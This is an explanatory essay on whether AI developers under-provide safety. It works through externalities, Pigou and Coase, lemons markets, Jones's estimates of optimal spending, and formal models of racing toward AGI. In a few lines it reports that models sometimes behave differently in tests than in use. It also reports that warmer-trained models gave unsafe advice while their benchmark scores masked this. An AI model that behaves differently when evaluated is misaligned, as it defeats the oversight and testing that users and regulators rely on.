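# Does Government Regulation Correct a Shortage of Safety in AI?

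## What it means to under-provide safety

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) decide, within the limits of the law, how much to spend on making their systems safe. They pay to test models before release, train them to refuse dangerous requests, and watch for misuse afterwards. Delaying a launch for more tests also costs them sales. Economists ask whether companies, left to themselves, would spend less on safety than would be best for everyone. Regulation might make up such a shortfall, but if there is none, or if legislators write the rules badly, regulation adds little besides cost and delay.

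The argument begins with the externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction and that the price does not include. Helbling (2010), in *What Are Externalities?*, a primer for the International Monetary Fund, notes that some of these side effects are tiny and that the large ones cause problems. Smoke is the textbook case. A factory and its customers both gain from a sale, but the people downwind breathe the soot without having had any say in the sale. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2024) uses this example in its guidelines for economic analysis, explaining that the factory's owner does not weigh the cost to the neighbours when deciding how much to produce.

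Some of the harm from AI falls on people who may never have dealt with the company that made it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence to which more than 100 experts contributed, give the example of a person whose intimate images are made with an AI system without their consent. The report also says that private firms have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. The most extreme such harm is catastrophe. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, count it among AI's externalities because frontier companies collect the gains while society and later generations carry the risk. Not every AI accident is external, though. If a chatbot gives a paying customer bad advice and the customer cancels, the company loses revenue and can see the problem without a regulator.

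Economists call it a market failure when parties pursuing their own interests leave society worse off than it could be. A large externality is one common cause. A government failure occurs when an intervention leaves society worse off than the imperfect market did. An industry can easily have both, because economists compare the market with the best available result but compare the intervention with the market's result.

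### How much safety is enough

More safety is not always better. A developer could eliminate the risk from a new model by never releasing it, but everyone who would have gained from the model would then go without. If the developer does plan to release it, each further round of testing costs money and will usually catch less than the round before. The sensible place to stop is where the last dollar spent prevents just one dollar of expected harm, meaning the size of the harm multiplied by its probability. Until then, each additional dollar prevents more than a dollar of expected harm, and after that the money would do more good elsewhere.

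A company under-provides safety when it spends less than the level at which one more dollar would prevent just one dollar of expected harm to everyone. This definition counts harm to everyone, while a company has a financial reason to count only the harm that costs it money.

Suppose a developer has three options, and an accident would do $1 billion of harm. The developer would pay $100 million of that, and other people would bear the remaining $900 million.

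| Safety spending | Chance of an accident | Expected harm to everyone | Developer's expected payment | Developer's total cost | Society's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 100 | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| 5 | 4% | 40 | 4 | 9 | 45 |
| 20 | 1% | 10 | 1 | 21 | 30 |

Spending 5 is cheapest for the developer, but society's costs would be lowest if it spent 20. The developer has added up its own costs correctly and made the spending decision its shareholders would want, so nobody has been reckless or even careless.

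Let p(s) be the chance of an accident when the developer spends s on safety, and let H be the total harm. Society does best when s + p(s)H is smallest, but the developer minimises s + p(s)L, where L is the part of the harm it pays for. If L is a tenth of H, the developer stops spending once another dollar prevents less than ten dollars of total expected harm. The first 5 prevents 60 of expected harm, or 12 per dollar, so the developer spends it. The next 15 would prevent 30, or 2 per dollar, which is worthwhile for society, but the developer doesn't spend it because it would get back only 3. The size of the shortfall depends on how much of the harm the developer pays for. It would spend the full 20 unprompted if it had to pay more than 500 of the 1,000 in harm, and nothing if it had to pay less than about 83.

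It is also possible to spend more than 20. If a further 40 removed the risk entirely, it would prevent only 10 of expected harm, so society's total cost would double from 30 to 60.

Now suppose the government orders the developer to spend 20, which is the right amount, and complying costs another 20 in paperwork and delay. This second cost is regulatory friction, meaning a cost that a rule imposes without a matching gain in safety. Society's total cost is now 50: 20 on safety, 20 on friction and 10 in remaining expected harm. Without the rule it was 45. People are worse off even though the market failure was real, the regulator picked the correct level of safety, and the chance of an accident fell by three quarters. The rule would have been worth having if the friction had come to less than 15.

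However, the verdict reverses if the accident would do 1,200 of harm instead of 1,000 and the developer would still pay 100. The same rule, with the same friction, then comes out slightly ahead, at 52 with the rule against 53 without it. If the harm is 10,000, the figures are 140 with the rule and 405 without it. So two people can agree on everything else about a rule, including its cost, and still disagree about whether to have it, only because they estimate the size of the worst accident differently. There is no firm figure for the gravest AI risks, where Faivre and Cen describe probability and expected harm as inherently speculative.

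### Taxing the harm

The Cambridge economist Arthur Pigou gave the classic account of this problem in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920). He compared an investment's return to the investor, which he called the private net product, with its return to society, the social net product. The two differ when someone serving a paying customer also benefits or harms third parties, who neither pay for the benefit nor receive compensation for the harm. For example, a man who builds a factory in a residential area spoils the neighbouring sites but owes nothing for the damage. If he invests in keeping his chimney from smoking, he saves the whole town the expense of extra washing and lighting, but receives little of those savings himself.

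Safety spending at an AI company looks much like spending on smoke prevention, in that it also benefits people who don't pay for it. It may also resemble spending on scientific research, which Pigou thought the most important case of this kind because the rewards of a discovery or an improved process often pass quickly from the inventor to the public. If a developer pays for a better way of testing models, its rivals may get to use it for free.

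The buyer and the seller cannot solve this problem in their own contract, since the harm falls on neither of them. Pigou argued that the state can, through "bounties and taxes", and he pointed to the special taxes on alcohol and the British petrol duty that paid for the roads. Economists now call a tax equal to the harm an activity does to others a Pigouvian tax. In the example above, the tax would be 90 if the developer spent nothing on safety, 36 if it spent 5 and 9 if it spent 20. Adding the tax to the developer's own costs of 10, 9 and 21 gives totals of 100, 45 and 30, the same as the costs to society. The tax makes the developer internalise the harm, which means it bears a cost it had imposed on others. It now spends 20 because that gives it the lowest total, and no official has to prescribe how it spends the money.

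The tax works only if the government has a good enough estimate of the harm to outsiders. If it put the harm below 400 when the true figure was 900, the tax would be too low to move the developer off 5. The tax also has to fall as safety rises. A flat charge on every new model would add the same amount to all three options, so it would not change the developer's choice. Faivre and Cen, who see good reasons to tax AI, concede that the harm from one more unit of an activity is often hard to estimate, and that a tax on a poor stand-in for the harm can charge too little or too much.

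Pigou wrote that a divergence between private and social returns makes only a prima facie case for intervention until one has looked at who would intervene. He described public authorities as "liable alike to ignorance, to sectional pressure and to personal corruption".

### Bargaining over the harm

In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960; reprinted in *The Firm, the Market, and the Law*, 1988), Ronald Coase asked when the people involved could solve the problem themselves. He discusses several old lawsuits, including one against a London confectioner who had used noisy mortars in his kitchen for decades before a doctor built a consulting room against its wall. The noise prevented the doctor from listening to his patients' chests, and the court granted him an injunction.

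Coase pointed out that the doctor and the confectioner could still have bargained after the injunction. If the machinery was worth more to the confectioner than quiet was to the doctor, the confectioner could have paid the doctor to put up with the noise. Had the confectioner won the case, a doctor who valued quiet more could have paid him to stop. Either way, the more valuable use prevails, and the court decides only who pays whom. This holds if legal rights are clear and bargaining costs nothing.

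The developer in the example could make the same sort of deal. Outsiders expect to lose 36 when it spends 5 on safety and 9 when it spends 20, so the higher spending is worth 27 to them. The higher spending raises the developer's own total cost from 9 to 21, an increase of 12. If outsiders pay the developer between 12 and 27 to spend 20, both sides are better off, and safety reaches its best level without a tax or a regulator. The developer would also choose 20 if the law instead made it compensate outsiders in full. But the deal creates a total gain of only 15, so it will not happen if arranging it costs more than that.

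Private deals over safety are hard to arrange. According to EPA, they require an ability to bargain, complete information and low transaction costs. Coase listed those costs as finding the people to deal with, negotiating, drawing up a contract, and checking that the other side keeps to it. He called it very unrealistic to assume that these steps cost nothing, and he accepted that private deals over city smoke would be costly because the smoke affects so many people. An AI developer's potential victims may number in the millions, and most could not know in advance that they would be harmed.

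Inspection is also difficult. Bengio and colleagues observe that developers know what safety problems arose while they were building a model and how it performed on internal tests, but much of this information never reaches outsiders. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), a mathematical model of firms that replace workers with AI, describes a related obstacle. It concerns lost consumer demand rather than safety, but the same difficulty applies. Rivals cannot verify a firm's internal choices, so a binding agreement among firms is impractical. Even with costless negotiation, each firm in the model would still do better by breaking the agreement.

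Coase, often cited as an opponent of regulation, believed that economists and policymakers had tended to overestimate its advantages. He also wrote that this belief does not determine how far regulation should go, and that government may well do better than private dealing where large numbers of people are involved. Sometimes doing nothing costs least. "All solutions have costs", he wrote, and the only way to choose among them is to study how markets, firms and governments handle the problem in practice.

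According to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), an externality alone is not enough to justify a regulation. Under the federal guidance *Regulatory Impact Analysis*, an agency that has identified a market failure should still first ask whether to regulate at all.

### Where the disagreement lies

Opinion on AI falls into three broad positions, each of which can be stated using the example's numbers. Those who want regulation think that developers bear only a small part of the harm they might cause and that any company that slows down loses out to its rivals. They want a rule that binds all competitors at once, and they expect its friction to be modest. Those who would leave the industry alone think either that developers already bear enough of the harm, through lost customers and damaged reputations, or that the friction would cancel out the gain. A third group would raise the developer's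 share from 100 towards 1,000 through insurance, private agreements and liability, which is a legal duty to pay for harm after it has happened. Liability works only as far as victims can prove their case and companies can pay.

Much of the disagreement is about facts, including whether competition lowers safety at AI companies. Bengio and colleagues say that firms which invest heavily in reducing risk may fall behind those that prioritise speed. Not all theoretical work supports this view. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a single company that supplies a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers unqualified legal advice about cancellations. In the model, competition generally pushes the agencies to invest more in safety than would maximise their industry's profit, while the supplier may invest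 too little because it does not collect the full value of the safety it creates. The model covers everyday errors but leaves out catastrophic risk, so it cannot show how competition affects safety against the accidents that worry people most.

Another question is what happened in comparable industries, where firms have competed under safety rules long enough to leave a record. The last question is whether rules for AI deliver safety worth their cost. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues found only limited evidence on how well AI risk management works in the real world. They warn that lawmakers may entrench measures that do not work if they act too early, or leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive data.

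## The case that developers spend too little because the harm falls on others

Those who believe the market fails here expect an AI company to spend too little on safety because it counts only its own losses. They would expect this even of a company so far ahead of its competitors that it could take as long as it liked over each release.

### Harm to people who bought nothing

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), a paper from the AI company OpenAI, cites a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens with a fault that could make them take longer to stop. A fault like this can hurt pedestrians, who did not choose the car, and car buyers have less reason to pay for pedestrians' safety than for their own.

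An AI system can harm people who didn't buy it. Courts use software to estimate the risk of releasing a defendant before trial, and if the software is biased, it harms the defendant rather than the court. Askell and colleagues also discuss facial recognition, which Microsoft warned in 2018 could help people invade privacy or suppress political speech. A company may want to build a system that nobody can misuse, if only to protect its reputation. But if nobody can make the company pay for misuse, safeguards may cost it more than they save. Microsoft asked for regulation that would require companies to invest in safeguards.

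Some victims have no way to respond. If AI makes people trust online sources less, everyone bears a little of the damage and nobody can say which company caused it. Future generations cannot boycott a company or sue it. The International AI Safety Report, by Bengio and colleagues, points out that even an obvious injury can be hard to trace to a particular design choice. The model's developer, the company that built an application on it, the business that deployed it and the user may all have contributed, and the report is uncertain whether existing liability law can cope.

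### Research that other developers can use

Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves no less of it for others and it is hard to stop anyone from using it. A published method for training models to refuse dangerous requests comes close. Suppose such a method costs $30 million to invent and would save each of five developers $20 million in accidents. Together they would save $100 million, but no developer would pay for the method alone. In this example, developers spend too little on safety even though each bears the full cost of its own accidents.

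According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), AI safety research has the features that usually justify public research grants, because its benefits spill over to others and most of its costs are fixed and upfront. The paper distinguishes small refinements of existing methods from exploratory work on quite different ways of building AI. It concludes that the market probably undersupplies exploratory work, but leaves open how much of it the world will need.

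The supplier in Tsoy's model of the travel agencies has a similar problem. In the main version, it is not liable for accidents, and they do not hurt its reputation. It therefore gains from a safer AI model only by charging businesses more for access, and it has to bargain with each one over the price.

The public-good argument has limits. It depends on other developers being able to use the research, so it would not apply to a company that was the only developer. It also doesn't cover all safety work, since testing one's own model before release mainly helps make that model safer. Gan (2026) notes in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that safety research can also make AI more capable, which gives a developer a commercial reason to do it.

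### Safety that buyers cannot see

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof used the second-hand car market to describe what happens when sellers know more about quality than buyers do. Suppose half the cars on sale are sound and worth $10,000 to a buyer, and the other half are "lemons" worth $4,000. A buyer who cannot tell them apart will offer no more than the average, $7,000. Owners of sound cars who want at least $8,000 then keep them, so only lemons remain and the price falls to $4,000. Buyers would pay $9,000 for a car they knew was sound, but owners cannot prove it.

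A developer has the same difficulty selling a safer model. Suppose $10 million of extra testing would make a model worth $15 million more to its customers. If customers can't tell that the model is safer, they won't pay more for it, and the developer loses the $10 million. Akerlof's car owners could only decide whether to sell, but a developer also decides how safe to make its product, so it has a reason to skip the testing. It has this reason even if all the harm falls on paying customers.

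Buyers of AI seem to have trouble judging how safe it is. Askell and colleagues compare them to airline passengers, who cannot check the aircraft's software, and add that neural networks' decisions are hard to explain. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained language models to sound warmer. The warmer models were 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Their scores on standard tests were similar, however, so a customer who compared those scores would have missed the difference.

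Customers can learn from accidents instead. That works for small, frequent failures, but Askell and colleagues warn that it leaves the public exposed to catastrophic or irreversible ones.

The developer may not know how safe its model is. Bengio and colleagues report that models sometimes behave differently in tests than in use, and that tests before release cannot anticipate every way a model might fail. A developer that overestimates its model's safety will spend too little even if it wants to protect everyone. A regulator would not necessarily do better, because it would have to rely on the same tests. Askell and colleagues say that regulators who cannot assess the risk may be too strict or too lenient.

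### Why other products are mostly safe

Other industries have all these problems too, yet most of their products are reasonably safe. Askell and colleagues credit customers, who avoid products with a bad record or pay less for them; courts, which make companies compensate the injured; and regulators, which set minimum standards where those pressures fall short. A company that expects to deal with all of them for years has good reason to be careful.

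Askell and colleagues expect market forces, liability law and regulation to put weaker pressure on developers to make AI safe. Customers can't judge the product, and courts may struggle to assign blame. Regulators need a detailed understanding of a difficult technology, and companies can move to a country with looser rules. Askell and colleagues also warn that badly designed regulation can discourage innovation and even increase the risk to the public.

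In 2019 they wrote that there was little regulation aimed at AI. By February 2026, Bengio and colleagues found that a few jurisdictions had begun to require some safety practices by law, though most practices remained voluntary. Bengio and colleagues also counted 12 companies that published or updated plans in 2025 for managing the risks of their most advanced models. So developers spend some money on safety without being forced to. This is consistent with the market-failure argument, which is only that they spend too little.

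### How much society should spend

In *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) tries to estimate how much should be spent to reduce the risk that AI kills everyone. He starts from the roughly $10 million that US government agencies put on preventing one death when they assess safety policies. At that rate, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person. That is more than a year of US gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the economy produces, which is about $85,000 per person. If the danger lies 10 to 20 years ahead, that could justify spending 5 to 10 percent of income every year until then.

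Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans faced a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent and gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP. People accepted that loss, but Jones concedes there is little to suggest it was the right amount.

What a risk is worth avoiding also differs from what people should spend on it, because the money may not do much good. Let *s* be the share of income that goes to reducing the risk. In Jones's model the best share satisfies

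*s* / (1 − *s*) = η × δ × *V*

where δ is the risk and *V* is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of average consumption. The remaining term, η, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. Jones takes *V* as 180, which is $10 million divided by annual consumption of $56,000. With a risk of 1 percent and a cautious guess of 0.01 for η, the product is 1.8 percent, so society should spend about 1.8 percent of GDP.

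The full model gives a much larger answer than 1.8 percent. Its standard case keeps the 1 percent risk and places the danger ten years away. It assumes that spending could remove at most half of the risk, and that spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best spending is then 15.8 percent of GDP a year, or 8.3 percent if the initial risk is only 0.5 percent. The answer is larger mainly because the standard case assumes that money reduces the risk much more. Neither assumption is based on a measurement of what safety spending achieves.

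Jones also works out when society should spend nothing, which is when the first dollar would prevent less than a dollar of expected loss. The model approximates that first dollar's return by multiplying three numbers:

- the fraction of the removable risk that a year's GDP would remove, 0.5 in the standard case;
- the number of years until the danger arrives, 10;
- the expected value of the lives that spending could save, 0.6 of a year's GDP.

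The result is 3, so the first dollar prevents about three dollars of loss. If spending could remove only a tenth of the risk instead of half, the result would be 0.6 and the best amount to spend would be zero. The best amount would also be zero if the initial risk were 0.1 percent.

To see how much the answer depends on such guesses, Jones ran 10 million simulations with randomly drawn values. The removable share of the risk ranged from 0 to 100%, and the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million.

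| Assumptions | Average best spending, share of GDP | Simulations where the best spending is zero | Simulations where it is at least 1% of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of up to 2%, future generations ignored | 8.1% | 33.1% | 65.1% |
| Risk of up to 2%, some weight on future generations | 18.4% | 15.0% | 84.2% |
| Risk of up to 10%, future generations ignored | 20.7% | 12.8% | 86.5% |

In the first row, optimal spending falls between zero and 1 percent of GDP in fewer than 2 percent of the simulations, so it is nearly always either zero or large. Because Jones chose the ranges, the one-third of simulations in which it is zero do not imply a one-in-three chance that spending nothing is right. His range for existential risk stops at 2 percent, which is cautious by the standards of AI researchers. A survey he cites of more than 2,500 of them found a median estimate of 5 or 10 percent, depending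 on the question, though these are only opinions. In the January 2025 draft, Jones called spending at least 1 percent of GDP optimal in most of the cases considered, but in the version issued by the National Bureau of Economic Research he writes that it "can be justified."

### What people spend now

With about 340 million people, the United States has a GDP of roughly $29 trillion on Jones's figures, so 1 percent of that is about $290 billion a year. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts all US private investment in AI in 2025 at about the same amount, $285.9 billion.

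Estimates of safety spending cover only parts of it. Charitable spending was tiny until recently. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that the world spent $10 million to $50 million on reducing AI risk in 2020. Charitable spending has grown quickly since. According to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest from mid-2026, the total that the donor adviser Longview Philanthropy had directed to AI risk rose from $89 million to $266 million in the first half of 2026. Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, plans to give up to $100 million in 2026. The largest funder, Coefficient Giving, gave about $1 billion across all its causes in 2025, and the OpenAI Foundation plans to give $1 billion across all its causes in 2026.

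For a generous upper estimate, suppose Coefficient Giving doubled its total and gave all of it to AI safety, and the OpenAI Foundation gave all of its $1 billion. With Longview giving at its current pace and the smaller funders included, the sum would be about $3.5 billion, or just over 1 percent of the $290 billion.

Governments now spend more than philanthropists do, a change that *A genealogy of AI safety* dates to around 2023. Still, US federal contracts and grants for all kinds of AI totaled only about $20.4 billion from 2013 to 2024, according to Stanford HAI.

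The developers' own spending is the largest unknown. Gan assumes that a leading developer devotes 5 percent of its computing power to safety research, but this is a starting point for a model, not a measurement. Five percent of the $285.9 billion of private investment would be about $14 billion. In 2024, researchers including Yoshua Bengio called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. A third of the private investment would be about $95 billion, still well below 1 percent of GDP.

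AI budgets have grown since 2025. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's share prospectus, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. But 5 percent of that would be $40 billion in total, compared with $290 billion every year. If Jones's larger figures are roughly right, the shortfall is far too big for gaps in the data to explain. But people already spend too much on this particular risk if one of the zero cases is right.

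### The developer's own stake

A sceptic might reply that a catastrophe would ruin the company that caused it and might kill its owners, so the company has reason enough to be careful. Developers are aware of the danger. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mowshowitz thinks the document plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

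Askell and colleagues accept part of this objection. They write that a disaster is not wholly external to a company if it also harms the company or its customers, but that the company may still give it too little weight. Suppose a developer is worth $1 trillion and could lower the chance of human extinction by a tenth of a percentage point for $5 billion. Considering only their investment, its shareholders would value the safeguard at a thousandth of $1 trillion, or $1 billion, and would turn it down. If a life is valued at $10 million, the same safeguard is worth $10,000 to each American, or $3.4 trillion in all.

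Counting the decision-makers' own lives hardly changes this. If 10,000 owners and employees each valued their life at $10 million, the safeguard would be worth another $100 million to them. The company has a reason to spend something to avoid ruin, but it considers only its own loss, which cannot exceed what it has.

The objection is much stronger for smaller accidents. If a failure would do $500 million of harm to the public but also cost the developer $2 billion in lost business, the developer has more than enough reason to prevent it, and a rule might add only paperwork. A company's potential losses give it too little reason to prevent harm when the harm falls entirely on others or far exceeds what the company is worth.

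People who run AI companies may also care about strangers. Askell and colleagues assume that companies care only about profit in order to study a worst case, but they do not find this plausible and warn that the assumption can be self-fulfilling. Concern for the public could close some of the gap in safety spending, but company accounts don't show how much.

### From a shortfall to a policy

In Jones's model, a single representative person both pays for safety and benefits from it, so there are no developers and none of the harm is external. The model can therefore be used to estimate what society should spend, but not to show that companies should be the ones to spend it or that rules would make the money effective. Jones does believe that the actions of AI companies have "huge externalities", and that without intervention the outcome is almost certainly inefficient, meaning that some change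 could benefit someone without hurting anyone else. But Jones leaves the choice of policy open, and ends the paper by asking whether governments should tax the chips that run AI and spend the revenue on safety research.

The right remedy depends on the cause of the safety shortage. Public grants can pay for research that everyone may use, but they don't help a customer who can't tell a safe model from a dangerous one. Reliable published test results would help that customer but would do less for third parties, because someone who knows that a model endangers strangers may buy it anyway. Protecting those strangers requires a measure such as a tax, liability or a rule, which changes what the developer or buyer has to pay or is allowed to do.

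Gan asks whether a developer should take extra computing power for safety from its paying customers or from its research into more capable models. Cutting that research also hurts customers, because it delays better models. Gan's standard case assumes a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, which falls to 51 percent if customers give up the computing power and the developer uses more of it early on. Under a more optimistic assumption of 25 percent, the chance falls to 14 percent. Which source involves the smaller loss depends on how the developer already uses its computing power. According to one leading developer's accounts for 2026, at least 73 percent of its spending on computing goes to uses other than serving paying customers. At that level, Gan finds that taking the power from capability research involves the smaller loss.

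In July 2026 a large group of economists published an appeal that is less specific than any of these proposals. According to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham organised the letter, and more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, had signed it on release. Two days later, Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) reported nearly 2,000 signatories.

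The signatories ask economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study the economics of far more powerful AI and to build "the incentives, guardrails, and institutions needed" to make it complement people and benefit society. The only risk they name is large-scale job displacement. They do not mention catastrophe or safety testing, and they propose no law, so someone could sign the letter and still oppose every safety rule now under discussion. Axios attributes the letter's broad support partly to this vagueness.

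John Cochrane of the Hoover Institution objected that policymakers would be acting before they had any idea what they were doing, and said that those who steered nuclear power had destroyed it. Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate who signed the letter, defended it by arguing that the industry's present course would push people out of meaningful work.

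## The case that competition makes the shortfall worse

Even a company with no rivals would give too little weight to the harm it does to others. Competition can reduce safety further, below the level developers would choose if they could decide together for their own benefit. In this race to the bottom, each firm cuts safety because the others do or might. All of them may want to slow down, but a firm that does so alone risks falling behind.

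*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman 2013; journal version 2016) presents the first formal model of such a race in AI. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has some level of skill and chooses how much care to take, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete safety). Care slows a team down, so its score is its skill minus its level of care, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner's level of care is 0.7, its AI has a 70 percent chance of working and otherwise causes a disaster.

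A team that takes slightly less care is more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster if it does. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. If the teams know neither their own skill nor anyone else's, each chooses care of

*s* = μ / (*e* × *n*)

or complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. Here *n* is the number of teams and μ is the range of skill, which shows how much skill matters compared with care. The remaining term, *e*, is what the model calls enmity. It runs from 0, for a team that doesn't mind who succeeds, to 1, for a team that thinks a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

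With two teams, μ of 1 and full enmity, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, so half of all races end in disaster. If both chose complete safety, each would still win half the time, without any disasters. The race therefore halves each team's expected gain. If enmity is only 0.5, both teams choose complete safety.

### Racing toward an expected loss

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI's arrival. In the model, when more firms share the same total resources, the industry devotes a larger share to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

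Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a firm that reaches AGI can expect to gain only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Firms still race above that level, even though AGI has then become so dangerous that the winner should expect to lose.

Suppose a firm worth $1 trillion would gain $100 billion by winning, but whoever builds AGI has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe that makes every firm worthless. The winner's expected gain is $85 billion and its expected loss is $150 billion, so the firm would rather nobody built AGI. But if four rivals are going to race regardless, the firm still faces an expected loss of $150 billion if it stays out. Joining gives it a one-in-five chance of winning, which reduces the expected loss to $133 billion, assuming that one more firm doesn't change the danger. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where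 two of the three economists work, that such firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

A firm that wants a slower race but cannot slow down alone has a selfish reason to want limits on everyone. This could explain why some AI executives warn about AI and ask for regulation while investing billions in the technology.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models the competition as a race to move first in which the risk of catastrophe doesn't affect any developer's decision, because all of them share it. This holds only if each developer expects about the same danger whoever moves first. If a developer's own haste adds to the danger, the developer has some reason to slow down, and how far it slows depends on how much it would lose by waiting.

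### What a month of delay costs a developer

Gan (2026) calculates that cost in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. The model covers a dangerous period that begins when AI can automate the engineering of machine learning and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three developers each decide how much of their computing power to use for making AI more capable. Each uses a fixed 5 percent for safety research and the rest to serve customers.

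A catastrophe at any of the three developers destroys them all. If no catastrophe occurs, each has a valuable company, and one also wins a prize for commercial leadership. A developer that arrives earlier is more likely to win the prize, but not certain to.

Delay can make the period safer because safety research continues in the meantime, and its discoveries reduce the danger from every later model. But delay also adds months with dangerous models in use. Gan calls the net benefit the value of a month, *V*. It is the amount by which total hazard over the whole period would fall if all the developers took a month longer. When hazard is small, it is close to the probability of catastrophe, so a total hazard of 0.12 means about an 11 percent chance.

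Suppose each company will be worth $100 billion and the prize is $300 billion. With three evenly matched developers, each has a one-in-three chance of the prize, so its expected stake is $200 billion. If one of them takes a month longer than the others, it loses in two ways:

- It receives its money a month later, which costs 0.25 percent of its stake, or $0.5 billion.
- Its chance of the prize falls by about 1.7 percentage points, which costs 2.5 percent of its stake, or $5 billion.

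A month's delay therefore costs the developer 2.75 percent of its stake. In return, its own models become less dangerous, but they account for only a third of the industry's hazard. The developer gets a third of *V*, so *V* has to be at least three times 2.75 percent, or about 8.3 percent, before it will accept the delay. In general, a developer accepts another month only if

*V* ≥ *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π

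where

- *N* is the number of developers, here 3;
- *r* is the monthly discount rate, the fraction of its value that money loses by arriving a month later, here 0.25 percent;
- κ (kappa) measures how much the prize depends on arriving early, here 0.075 a month, which means that a one-year lead multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by 2.5;
- π (pi) is the prize's share of everything the industry stands to gain, here one half.

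Gan divides the 8.3 percent into three parts. Discounting accounts for 0.25 percentage points, and would do so even if the developers acted as one. The hazard externality adds 0.50, because each developer counts only a third of the hazard it creates by rushing. The contest for the prize adds the remaining 7.5.

Now suppose a common rule binds all three competitors. If they all take a month longer, nobody's chance of winning the prize changes, and the industry gets the full benefit of the lower hazard. They should accept the delay if *V* is at least 0.25 percent, one thirty-third of the earlier threshold.

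| Situation | Value a month must have, percent | Computing power spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers race | 8.3 | 50% | 75% |
| Race without the hazard externality | 2.75 | 3.1% | 33% |
| Race without the contest | 0.75 | 0.33% | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25 | 0.06% | 6% |

The dangerous period lasts 18 months when developers race and 69 months under the common rule. In the case without the contest, a lottery awards the prize, so speed doesn't affect who wins. In the case without the hazard externality, each developer counts all the hazard from its own research but still competes for the prize.

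### How much of the danger comes from the contest

A common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points, from 75 to 6 percent. The contest's share of this drop depends on whether the contest or the hazard externality is removed first. Removing the contest first lowers the chance from 75 to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the drop. Removing the hazard externality first lowers it from 75 to 33 percent, and removing the contest after that accounts for the remaining 27 points, or 39 percent of the drop. The contest's average share over the two orders is 65 percent.

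The order matters because the two forces, competition and developers' undercounting of the hazard, multiply each other. Under competition, a developer loses 2.5 percent of its stake for each month of delay. Because the developer counts only a third of the hazard, that loss adds 7.5 points to the hurdle. Gan attributes all 7.5 points to competition, but 5 of them would disappear if developers counted the full hazard from their own research. Developers race at full speed only when both forces are present; with either one alone, they spend very little on capability research.

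The inputs are assumptions for a scenario, not estimates. The number of developers, the 18 months and the 75 percent risk come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI forecasts. Gan also assumes that racing developers spend half their computing power on capability research. At that speed *V* is 8.3 percent, of which discounting and the hazard externality can account for only 0.75, so Gan sets κ high enough to account for the rest. The 7.5 is therefore the strength the contest would need to produce such a race, not a measure of its actual strength.

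The contest matters less if AI is less dangerous. When Gan starts from a 25 percent risk instead of 75, a common rule reduces it to about 4 percent, and the contest's average share of the gap falls from 65 to 44 percent. If the risk at full speed is below about 12 percent, discounting and the hazard externality are enough in the model to make developers race at least that fast, even without a contest. AI researchers typically put the risk at 5 or 10 percent in surveys, and someone who accepts those figures would have little reason, on this model, to blame competition in particular.

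The common rule in the table is also extreme, since it nearly stops capability research for years. If it could delay arrival by no more than 12 months, it could at best reduce the risk from 75 to 47 percent. The whole benefit depends on safety research making progress in the extra time. Without that progress, delay would only prolong the danger, and even developers acting together would not slow down.

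One developer acting alone reduces the risk much less than a common rule does. If it cuts its capability research to 0.06 percent, the level under the common rule, its two rivals cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk falls to 57 percent. Developers also respond to better safety research by racing harder, which offsets part of its benefit. Making safety research a quarter more productive would lower the risk from 75 to 63 percent if developers kept the same speed, but in the model the risk falls only to 66 percent.

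Gan's common rule maximises the developers' profits. It doesn't account for customers, who would wait longer for better AI, or for everyone else a catastrophe would hurt. The gap between racing and the common rule therefore shows how much profit the developers lose by competing, and the best speed for society could be faster or slower than the one the common rule sets.

### Whether more rivals make it worse

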